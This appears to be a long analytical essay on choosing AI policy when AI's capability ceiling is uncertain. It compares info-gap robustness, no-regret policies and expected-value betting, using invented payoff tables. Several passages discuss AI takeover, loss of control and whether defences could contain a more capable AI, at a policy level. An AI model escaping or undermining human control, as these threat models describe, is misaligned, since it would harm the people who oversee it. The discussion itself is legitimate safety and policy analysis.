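| 12.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Equal |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | Restriction |
| 16 | 0 | 0.30 | Restriction |
| 40 | fails at the estimate | 0.10 | Restriction |

The ranking flips at a requirement of about 12.7. Ben-Haim would not consider this a defect, since he thinks preferences should depend on needs. An engineer designing a bridge can usually find the requirement in a regulation or a contract, but nobody has set one for AI policy. Anyone who already favours restriction or reporting could therefore choose a requirement that supports it. The table shows the whole range of requirements, which at least makes that choice visible.

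Reporting has no robustness at a requirement of 16, because its predicted value is exactly 16 and any fall in the ceiling would make it miss the requirement. The Sacramento transport plan was fragile for the same reason.

Restriction is better on opportuneness because it could yield a windfall of 80 if the ceiling is 0.23 above the estimate, whereas reporting is never worth more than 20.

In this example, the more robust action is also at least as likely to succeed, even though nobody has stated a probability. Reporting is worth 12 or more at every ceiling from 0.2 upwards, and restriction only from 0.27 upwards, so reporting succeeds whenever restriction does. Ben-Haim (2010) describes conditions under which robustness can serve as a proxy for the probability of success. He also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors often use robust strategies in settings where competition should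 eliminate those who bet badly.

The example meets such conditions because both actions fail on the same side of the estimate, when the ceiling is too low. As long as both actions meet the requirement at the estimate, its value has no effect on which action is more robust. The estimate matters a great deal when actions fail on different sides of it, or in the middle of the range.

### Is the measure only local?

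Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began a campaign against info-gap theory at the end of 2006, when the theory was spreading among Australian ecologists. He calls it "voodoo decision theory", and Ben-Haim calls his criticism tendentious. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) objects mainly that the measure is local and that it is a special case of maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

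The first objection is more damaging. Ben-Haim recommends the theory for problems in which even the best models and data are highly uncertain, yet robustness depends only on how a plan performs between the estimate and the nearest failure. Suppose the estimate of the ceiling is again 0.6 and a government is comparing two plans. The narrow plan meets the requirement only if the ceiling is between 0.45 and 0.75. The broad plan meets it unless the ceiling is between 0.70 and 0.72.

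| Plan | Ceilings at which it fails | Share of the range | Error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | below 0.45 and above 0.75 | 70% | **0.15** |
| Broad | 0.70 to 0.72 | 2% | 0.10 |

The narrow plan is more robust by Ben-Haim's measure, although it fails across 70 per cent of the range. Sniedovich (2009), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, gives a similar example on an infinite scale, where the preferred option fails everywhere except in a region around the estimate.

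He also proved that widening the range of possible values does not change the result once the range extends slightly past the nearest failure. If ceilings up to 10 were possible, the two plans would still score 0.15 and 0.10. RDM has the opposite problem, since its failure counts depend on the range of futures sampled. An info-gap analyst avoids that dependence by ignoring everything beyond the nearest failure.

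Sniedovich (2022) points out in *Review 2-2022* that engineers have used the same measure since about 1962 under the name "radius of stability". They use it to find how large a disturbance a system can take before it becomes unstable. This makes sense when they know the system's normal operating point and expect small disturbances. Sniedovich (2012) argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* that it makes no sense when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which values are more likely.

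A poor estimate can also change the recommendation. In his 2007 paper, Sniedovich divides a sum between two assets, with a required return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three-fifths of the money in the first asset. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, with a robustness score almost twice as high. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the share in the first asset rises from zero to 100%. An investor who trusts none of these estimates has no reason to prefer one of the resulting portfolios over the others.

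In his 2010 answers to common questions, Ben-Haim replies that the sets around the estimate keep growing, usually without limit, so the analysis is not confined to a neighbourhood of the estimate. He also does not assume that the estimate is right, since the purpose is to find out how wrong it can be. In his 2012 paper he adds that low robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while high robustness justifies it over a wide area.

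This is a good defence when a single plan is very robust. Reporting is worth at least 10 at every ceiling, so the quality of the estimate doesn't matter if the requirement is 10. In less extreme cases, somebody has to decide how much robustness is enough. Ben-Haim treats this as a value judgement, which planners can make by looking at similar problems and at how bad failure would be. But they also need some idea of how far off the estimate might be, and his theory is meant for cases where they have no such idea.

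The reply fails for rankings like the one in the table. Although the sets can grow without limit, the calculation for each plan stops at its first failure, so the narrow plan still ranks ahead. In 2009, Jim Hall, an engineer who has used info-gap theory, and a colleague suggested fixing this by assuming that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. This gives a reason to care most about nearby failures, but the narrow plan would be the better bet only if nearly all the probability lay close to 0.6. The assumption is also a claim about likelihood, and Ben-Haim designed the theory to work without such claims.

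### Is it maximin under another name?

Sniedovich's second objection is a theorem that a planner who maximises info-gap robustness is following maximin. The equivalence shows up in a game where the planner chooses an action and a horizon, and the ceiling then takes its worst value within that horizon. The planner scores the size of the horizon if the action still meets the requirement, and zero if it doesn't. With a requirement of 12, reporting with a horizon of 0.40 scores 0.40, because the worst ceiling is 0.2 and reporting is worth exactly 12 there. A horizon of 0.41 scores zero. The best score an action can guarantee is therefore its info-gap robustness, and maximin picks the action for which that score is highest.

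Ben-Haim replies that the two can't be the same because they sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose planners know that the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.5, so the ceiling could be as low as 0.1. At that ceiling, restriction would be worth −8 and reporting 11, so maximin favours reporting. Neither action guarantees 15, but planners who need 15 may still choose restriction because it provides that much over a wider range of ceilings.

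Sniedovich answers that this compares info-gap with only one version of maximin, in which the horizon is fixed in advance. He is right about the mathematics, and the theorem undermines the claim in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that info-gap is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Ben-Haim concedes that a suitable maximin model can always describe the behaviour of someone using info-gap.

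The theorem doesn't make the method useless, however. Planners who know what result they need but not how wrong their estimate could be can't apply the fixed-horizon version of maximin, but they can still calculate the robustness of each action. Sniedovich even says in a 2007 paper that the flaw is relying on the neighbourhood of a single estimate, and that using maximin is not itself a mistake.

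Sniedovich and Ben-Haim do agree that info-gap is not a disguised form of probability. David Fox, a statistician who had published papers using the method, wrote to fellow statistician Andrew Gelman that he suspected it was equivalent to a Bayesian analysis that starts from an uninformative probability distribution. In the discussion of Gelman's blog post *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, Sniedovich replied that a Bayesian judges every option by the same distribution, whereas maximin judges each option by its own worst case. Ben-Haim answers that the sets are compatible with infinitely many distributions and don't imply any particular one. Gelman could not see the point of the method, but said he had not put in the effort to understand it.

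### Comparisons with RDM

The October 2012 issue of the journal *Risk Analysis* contained papers by both men and a comparison of info-gap with RDM. The comparison, *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012), used both methods to assess paths for greenhouse gas emissions. It assumed that the climate might change abruptly beyond some threshold, and that people might learn about the threshold over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. The methods also differed in the order of the analysis, the treatment of gains and losses, and the use of imprecise information about probabilities.

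The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a single problem with few options. Sniedovich (2011), in another of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, notes that a draft of the study compared four strategies in 2,662 futures. He argues that with so few, the team could easily have checked every strategy in every future instead of measuring robustness around an estimate. According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both show decision makers the trade-offs. Sniedovich sees this as a retreat, since Ben-Haim's books recommend choosing the most robust option. Showing the trade-offs is still a sensible way to use info-gap, because planners learn more from a set of curves for different requirements than from a single winner.

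In a later study of water supply, carried out in 2016, Roach and colleagues compared info-gap with robust optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for good plans. Ben-Haim's 2024 paper reports that robust optimisation gave them cheaper plans. They attributed the higher cost of the info-gap plans to info-gap's more stringent test of robustness. But they applied info-gap only to a list of plans drawn up beforehand, so robust optimisation's search may explain some of the difference.

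An RDM analyst who sampled the whole range evenly would find that the narrow plan fails in about 70 per cent of futures and the broad plan in about 2 per cent. An info-gap analyst would warn that the futures in which the broad plan fails are close to the best estimate. Planners who trust their estimate would want to know this, and they could not learn it from a count of failures.

### One estimate for two worlds

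Info-gap is poorly suited to uncertainty about the capability ceiling, because the low-ceiling and high-ceiling worlds come from rival accounts of how AI's abilities turn into effects, not from small departures from a shared estimate. People torn between the two accounts might choose 0.6 as a compromise even though they think a ceiling near 0.6 is the least likely outcome. When they widen the horizon from there, they first test futures that neither side expects. At a requirement of 12, restriction tolerates an error of 0.33, which covers ceilings down to 0.27 but not the low-ceiling world, where critics say restriction does harm.

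The estimate also determines whether restriction or open release is more robust, because restriction fails if the ceiling is too low and open release fails if it is too high. Suppose the requirement is 0, meaning that a policy must do no worse than inaction. Restriction meets it when the ceiling is above about 0.17, and open release, worth 30 − 90u, meets it when the ceiling is below about 0.33. If the estimate is 0.2, open release tolerates an error of 0.13 and restriction 0.03. If it is 0.3, the figures are reversed. People who disagree about access to powerful models usually also disagree about the ceiling, so each side would start from its own estimate and find its own policy more robust.

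Even an agreed estimate might not settle which policy is more robust, because capability has no natural unit and info-gap theory doesn't determine whether to measure error as a difference or a ratio. If the estimate is 0.24, open release tolerates an error of 0.09 and restriction 0.07. The order reverses when error is measured as a ratio, because restriction still does no harm if the estimate is 1.44 times the true ceiling, while open release tolerates a true ceiling only 1.39 times the estimate.

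Info-gap would be more useful within each world. Someone who accepts the low-ceiling account could estimate how quickly outsiders copy leading models, then ask how wrong that estimate can be before open release does more harm than good. Someone who accepts the high-ceiling account could do the same for restriction. Neither could use the calculation to decide which account to believe. Of the three interventions in the invented table, only reporting can be chosen without estimating the ceiling, and only if the minimum value the government will accept is 10 or lower.

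## The case for AI policies that help whichever future arrives

Many people who work on AI strategy prefer actions, such as mandatory reporting, that they can support without first settling how capable AI can become. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy share this preference for different reasons.

### Bostrom's robustly positive work

The preference goes back at least to the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what anyone can usefully do about a technology whose effects are so hard to foresee. He worries that well-meant work could backfire. For example, solving certain technical problems might speed up the development of machine intelligence more than it advances methods of controlling it. To limit this risk, he prefers problems that are "robustly positive-value", meaning that solving them would "make a positive contribution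 across a wide range of scenarios". He also wants the means to be "robustly justifiable", or acceptable from a wide range of moral views.

Bostrom considers a wide range of scenarios, but not all of them. He is looking for work that people need to finish before an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence, so his scenarios mostly belong to the high-ceiling world. They differ in how fast AI advances, who builds it and whether anyone can control it.

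Even within that range, Bostrom finds it hard to be sure whether an intervention would help or harm. If AI advances slowly, early cooperation between AI projects probably encourages more cooperation later. If AI advances fast, a single project working alone might end up in charge of everything, which would at least rule out later conflict between rivals. Moderate cooperation could instead leave several equally powerful projects competing. Bostrom suspects that this would mostly happen where competition was harmless, because the partners would otherwise have prevented it.

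Bostrom is fairly confident that two aims would do more good than harm. One is strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations", arguments that could reverse people's views about what to aim for. The other is building capacity, for example by developing a network of well-informed donors who can move their money when priorities change. Both aims are useful in many scenarios, largely because they postpone the choice between more specific actions. Bostrom also supports technical safety research, but warns that some of it would help people build more capable AI.

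Another of his proposals is robust because it takes effect only under a set condition. Under a "windfall clause", a company promises to share its profits with all of humanity if they exceed some enormous sum, perhaps a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs almost nothing if AI never makes the company that rich, and is worth a great deal if it does and the company keeps its word. Few AI policies can be made conditional in this way. For example, a restriction meant to contain a superintelligence has to take effect before anyone knows whether superintelligence is possible.

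In *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant thought Bostrom's principle sounded like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown, which is usually a mistake. The participant also suggested a defence that Bostrom had not made. People may overestimate the good their projects do and underestimate the harm, and favouring robust projects would help correct this. On that view, robustness is a rule of thumb for maximising expected value, and anyone who could correct the bias directly would no longer need it.

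### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the same rule from the opposite expectation about AI. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay starts by rejecting risk probabilities as a basis for policy, as they had already done in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In that earlier essay, they grant that existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, since firm evidence might come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions.

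The later essay distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly describing events that could still go either way, so more observation would change the figure much less. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disastrous harm by acting against the intentions of its developers or users, to the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could help establish whether it is. They therefore want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for instance by funding research on how attackers actually use AI.

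Better probabilities would still not be enough for a cost-benefit calculation, because Narayanan and Kapoor think it is also uncertain whether the policies would help or harm. They also reject compromise between the two worldviews as a general solution, because restriction helps under one worldview and harms under the other, while open release does the opposite. Compromise does work for research budgets, which a government can divide between the two camps' questions. They think transparency requires no compromise because it reduces risk under either worldview.

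They therefore argue that policies should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values and should "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. These two principles closely match Bostrom's two tests, although Bostrom was preparing for superintelligence and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the idea is coherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about probabilities can also count against them. They argue that restricting access to AI would make its risks worse in the long run, but if nobody can estimate the risk from unrestricted AI, it is hard to see how they can know that restriction increases it. They can reply that they identify specific ways restriction does damage, and that these don't depend on a probability estimate. That is a good reason to think restriction does some harm, but a weaker reason to think the harm exceeds the benefits in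 a high-ceiling world.

### Four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred strategy is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb and recover from harm. They take the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with three other ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution require officials to identify dangers before people start using the technology, which is difficult with AI. Liability applies after harm occurs, but courts may struggle to establish what caused it. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can specify beforehand, such as the theft of a powerful model.

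They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Foundations for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Helps | Helps |
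| Direct measures that help in either case | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for cyber-defenders | Helps | Helps |
| Measures that promote competition and wide access | Open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one | Helps | May make AI harder to control |

The first three groups are their "no regret" policies, which they hope both camps will support. Some placements are debatable, but the fourth group is the hardest to reconcile with their principles because, by their own account, it could do harm if they are wrong about AI. They still advise governments to pursue it cautiously "for now", while getting better at changing course.

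Their argument draws on their case against nonproliferation. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so effective limits would need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh enforcement. Criminals could ignore a licensing rule. If limits did work, many products would depend on a few models and share their flaws, much as Windows machines in the 2000s shared weaknesses that computer worms exploited to spread. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed to study the most powerful systems closely. A government relying on restriction would also have little protection if someone leaked a model.

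Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the habit of central control could help create the danger it is supposed to prevent. One of their examples is a developer that gives its AI access to a user's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. Each such step gives AI systems more information about people and more authority over them.

This is a serious case against restriction, but it depends on a forecast of how well restriction would work. If restriction would fail even in a high-ceiling world, it never becomes beneficial, and open release does less additional harm because dangerous actors would obtain powerful AI anyway. If restriction could delay those actors by several years, and developers could use that time to make AI safer, these policies would again be good in one world and bad in the other. A government that pursues the fourth group is therefore betting either that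 AI is a normal technology or that restriction can't contain a superintelligence. Being ready to change course makes this bet less risky for some measures than for others, because a legislature can merge competing regulators but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### RAND's comparison of two mistakes

Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's 2026 report on forecasting, arrive at robustness by comparing the consequences of preparing for transformative AI too late and too early. Preparing too early looks like the less harmful mistake. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, while regulators improvise and better-organised countries take the lead. If governments prepare in the 2020s and transformative AI arrives in 2050, they have apparently lost little, because the specialists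 they trained and the testing facilities they built will be useful anyway.

They also set out the case against this reasoning. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems. Premature regulation may favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and may block open-source developers or prevent defenders from using current AI tools. These harms are easy to underrate because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never attempted. The reasoning can also justify almost unlimited spending, since someone can always cite a small chance of catastrophe to support another precaution.

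The two cases largely concern different measures. Preparing early seems to impose a small burden when it means hiring experts and testing AI systems, and a large one when it means restrictive rules. Sarma and colleagues can therefore accept much of both cases, and they divide policies along these lines. The investments worth making under any forecast include government expertise, monitoring, safety research inside AI companies, and better forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues expect these investments to remain useful if developers change how they build AI, because they strengthen institutions without relying on one technical design.

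Other strategies make sense only under particular assumptions about timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if transformative AI will come soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense if it will come later. Officials who choose such a strategy should state their assumption and review it as evidence comes in. Retraining is harder to classify. A government could wait for signs of unemployment before paying for it, but passing the laws and setting up the programmes takes years, so that work has to start before the signs appear.

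For security policy, Sarma and colleagues again compare costs and advise planning for the earlier of the plausible dates. They also write that plans for demanding scenarios often provide tools that are useful in easier ones. This is plausible for skilled staff and testing facilities, but it would be a poor argument for restrictions, which may be essential in the most demanding scenario and harmful in an easier one.

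Their test varies the date and the technical approach much more than how capable AI can become, so it can miss that a policy which helps in some scenarios does harm in others. They want the American government to support domestic AI research and computing infrastructure continuously, regardless of forecasts, because such investments take years to produce results and interruptions would help competitors. That could be good advice whenever transformative AI arrives. But if AI can escape human control, faster progress could do harm at any date, as Bostrom warned.

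### Agreement without a shared forecast

Much of the appeal of robust policies is political, since people who disagree about the risks of AI can still support them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some experts find it implausible that people could lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the results could be. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will resolve the underlying differences in worldview. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies the argument for RDM to AI developers' safety policies, warning of gridlock when people have to agree on assumptions before they can act. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

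Some people reach similar policy conclusions from different forecasts. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. The reason it gives is that slowing down would weaken defenders while attackers kept improving, which matters even more if AI is not a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written a joint statement with the people behind AI 2027, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues thank both Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, for feedback on their report, though this doesn't mean either endorsed it.

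Robust policies can also seem more legitimate to people who think a state may not restrict freedom because of disputed beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill, which united people sceptical of catastrophic risk. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress who, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, mostly objected that the government was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they did not share. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics themselves, so they are partly describing their allies, but their account plausibly explains why a law that only makes sense in a high-ceiling world would struggle to win over people who don't expect one.

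Under the legitimacy argument, however, a ban needs a justification that reasonable people can't reject, while a decision not to regulate needs none, even though that decision may expose people to a risk they would reasonably refuse. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near could say that building it without their consent also violates their freedom.

Agreement is also easier when the terms are general. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, propose two goals that they hope can make a polarised argument more productive. One is for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and the other is a security system that keeps rival powers reasonably stable. People who want strict limits on powerful models and people who want them released freely could both accept these goals. The LessWrong reply also calls for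 the United States and its allies to keep control over the direction of AI. That might mean tighter export controls on chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor classify as nonproliferation and oppose.

### Harmless is not the same as sufficient

A policy that does no harm in any world may still be too weak to deal with the main danger in each, because the no-regret test doesn't measure the size of a policy's effect. Bostrom partly guards against this by also asking whether a problem is "elastic", meaning that a little extra effort would make a large difference. World peace would be good in almost any scenario, but he doubts that a few more people working on it would achieve much. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule has no equivalent requirement.

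An invented example shows how small the effect can be. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI in a high-ceiling world is 30 per cent. A new early-warning system would detect the danger in time in nine cases out of ten, but the government has the legal power to act on only one warning in ten.

| Share of dangers detected | Share of warnings the government can act on | Remaining chance of losing control |
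|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |
| 90% | 80% | 8.4% |

The warning system helps, but even a perfect one would leave most of the risk in place, because most of the improvement comes from the power to stop a dangerous system. That power is a restriction, and in a low-ceiling world officials might use it in response to false alarms or to protect established companies. It would then fail the no-regret test, even though the warning system would pass and needs that power to be effective.

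Voluntary company policies have a similar limitation. Responsible scaling policies, for example, tie a developer's decisions about powerful models to safety conditions. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes them as strong at controlling deployment within one organisation but weak at adapting to events outside it. Such a policy may do no harm in any scenario, but it can't stop a competitor from releasing a dangerous model.

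The no-regret measures may also be insufficient in a low-ceiling world, where Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people and companies using AI to gain power and wealth at others' expense. Protecting the press and labour markets would help, but promoting competition belongs to their fourth group. A government that adopted only what both camps accept would therefore leave out promoting competition, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider important, and the restrictions that many people who expect a high ceiling consider essential.

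Defenders can reply that governments can adopt the no-regret measures now, learn more, and take stronger action once they know which world they are in. Bostrom's strategic analysis and capacity building have the same purpose, but this approach depends on having enough time. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues accept that if these leaders are right, many of the recommended preparations may not be ready. They conclude that governments should begin immediately with whatever they can do fastest. That is sensible advice, but it adds speed as a requirement, and a measure that helps in every scenario may still be too slow to meet it.

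The case for these policies also depends on people acting on what they learn. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a promising AI system, then discovers that a completely different approach would be somewhat safer. The developers could abandon their work, or they could find reasons to doubt the discovery. More research and better monitoring would help only if the developers were willing to give something up.

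The no-regret measures most likely to be sufficient are those that block harm directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people would lose control only if AI systems had the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that gave them the opportunity. Reliably removing any one of these conditions would therefore prevent loss of control. Monitoring and incident reporting mostly help people to notice the conditions, whereas stronger computer security and better-protected infrastructure reduce the opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such defences as the main protection against both misaligned AI and criminals. People who disagree about the capability ceiling can still support these defences, because better security is useful in either world. But to decide whether the defences are sufficient, they would have to judge whether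 a far more capable AI could get past them.

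## The case for maximising expected value and betting on the scenarios that matter most

Even a government that invests in better computer security has to decide how much to spend and whether to restrict powerful models as well. People who favour maximising expected value think nobody can make such decisions without weighing the scenarios, so it is better to state the weights.

### Every choice implies odds

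Suppose a government can adopt only one of the actions in the invented payoff table and chooses reporting. Reporting has the highest expected value only at probabilities between 0.2 and about 0.27, so the government is acting as if it held a rather precise view on the ceiling, even if it says it has none. Inaction is not the best choice at any probability. If officials wrote down the odds that would justify their policy, others could at least dispute those odds.

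Officials could reply that they are not trying to get the best average result, but rules that ignore probabilities can let a very unlikely scenario determine the choice. If the high-ceiling world had one chance in a thousand, open release would have an expected value of 29.9 and restriction −19.9, but minimax regret would still select restriction. Critics therefore regard minimax regret as an extreme form of ambiguity aversion. An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving out far-fetched scenarios, but deciding which scenarios are far-fetched requires a judgement about their probability.

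### Leverage

The expected value of preparing for a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by the strategy's leverage, which is the impact the strategy would have if the scenario occurred. A researcher might be able to do 50 units of good in a scenario with a 10 per cent chance, or 2 units in one with a 90 per cent chance. Preparing for the unlikely scenario would then do 5 units of good on average, and preparing for the likely one would do 1.8. She should therefore prepare for the unlikely scenario, even though her work will probably be wasted.

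Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three dates by which AI research might become fully automated: 2027, 2035 and 2045. People sometimes argue that the earliest date deserves the most effort because, if AI arrives soon, a takeover is more likely and fewer people will have worked on preventing it. MacAskill and Taylor think this argument leaves out how good the future would be if the work succeeded.

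They divide leverage into two parts. Takeover impact is how much someone can reduce the probability of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without one. Trajectory impact is how much someone can improve a future without a takeover, for instance by preventing a coup, multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover.

To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, they assume that nearly all of that value lies in the best possible futures and that any one of four failures would rule those futures out. Each author then estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given that people had avoided the ones listed before it.

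| Chance of avoiding the failure (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Another global catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People fail to develop those values well or to bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
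| **Published product** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

The middle date comes out best largely because one danger falls and another rises as the date gets later. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in the United States, if it gains a decisive lead, at 22 per cent in the 2027 scenario and 7 per cent in the 2045 one, since slower progress gives institutions time to react. Between the same two scenarios, the chance that China gains such a lead rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power would then be about as likely as not.

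Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and 54 per cent more by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may be able to do this. They think donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a hurry, so donors should focus on scenarios nearer 2035. They tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on even later scenarios, in which they expect takeover to be less likely.

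These figures are fragile. The two authors' estimates of the value of the future in the 2027 scenario differ almost fivefold, and Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. Both authors say that the shortest timeline could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the main result to be the conceptual point that anyone comparing scenarios has to ask what success would be worth in each, as well as how likely it is.

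In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Oscar Delaney leans towards shorter timelines and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which advanced AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. Fewer people will have had a chance to help if AI arrives soon, and the near future is easier to predict. Switching from an early date to a later one is also easier than the reverse, although some work, such as building a movement, takes years and can't be rushed.

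Some of Delaney's considerations depend on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. An optimist will find most of the remaining danger in unusually short timelines, while a pessimist will find most of the hope in long ones. Delaney also thinks that people with identical forecasts should do different work, because staff at AI companies can have influence almost immediately, but a high-school student will have little for years.

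A reader of his summary suggested a grid with interventions as rows, timelines as columns, and a rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. An intervention that rated high in every column would appeal to anyone very unsure about dates. The same grid would be useful for ceilings if the cells could also hold negative values.

### From dates to ceilings

Both works compare scenarios that differ in when AI arrives, and say little about how capable it can become. Their method also applies to that second question, because anyone choosing between a world where AI capabilities level off early and one where they go much further needs to estimate how likely each world is and how much their work could change it. Delaney's point about specialisation applies too, since an expert on competition law and an expert on AI control could agree on the odds and still work on different worlds.

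His argument about switching applies less well to the ceiling. Someone who has prepared for AI in 2027 will know by 2028 whether it has arrived, but there is no date by which they will know the ceiling, since an AI that has not yet transformed the world might still do so.

The larger difference is that preparing for the wrong ceiling can do harm, while preparing for the wrong date mostly wastes effort. Forethought's two components help explain how. S is the probability of avoiding takeover and V is the value of the future if people avoid it, so the prospect as a whole is worth S × V. MacAskill and Taylor assume for simplicity that a strategy improves either S or V, though they acknowledge that many improve both. Restricting access to powerful models could improve S but reduce V, by making takeover less likely and concentrating power in a few firms.

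Suppose, using illustrative figures, that in the high-ceiling world restriction raises S from 0.70 to 0.80 and lowers V from 1 to 0.95. Expected value, S × V, then rises from 0.70 to 0.76. In the low-ceiling world takeover is impossible, so S is already 1 and restriction only lowers V, which reduces expected value by 0.05. Restriction therefore raises expected value overall only if the high-ceiling world has a probability above about 45 per cent. If the future at stake in the high-ceiling world is ten times as valuable, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent.

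### Is little at stake if the ceiling is low?

That drop is the basis of a common argument that people should act as if the ceiling is high, because their actions matter much less if it is low. Whether the argument holds depends on what the action does in the low-ceiling world. If the action does harm L there and good H in the high-ceiling world, it has a higher expected value than doing nothing when the probability of the high-ceiling world is above L ÷ (L + H).

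| Harm if the ceiling is low | Good if the ceiling is high | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | any above zero |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 100 | 80% |

The argument is sound for actions near the top of the table. Research on controlling a superintelligence would be useless if nobody could build one, but we would lose only the researchers' time and the cost of their experiments. Someone who thinks a high ceiling is unlikely can support some of this work for the same reason that people insure their houses.

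The advice to "act as if the ceiling is high" fails for actions near the bottom. Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentrating control of AI worsens the risks in a low-ceiling world, so they would not agree that little is at stake there. Someone who wants to restrict access anyway has to compare how much is at stake in the low-ceiling and high-ceiling worlds, and the advice leaves out that comparison.

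Defenders of expected value can reply that H is enormous, perhaps because it includes every life that would follow if humanity survived. With H at a million and L at 400, a probability of 0.04 per cent would be enough. But then an extremely unlikely scenario would determine the policy, which is what they dislike about minimax regret. They can rightly say that they at least considered its probability, but this will not reassure someone who thinks the probability was a guess.

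### Plan A, a strategy for the high-ceiling world

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has since published a strategy whose case depends heavily on how good its best outcome would be. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course it calls Plan A and recommends rather than predicts.

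Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The Project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of those. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies may keep training stronger models up to a legal limit, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause development when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

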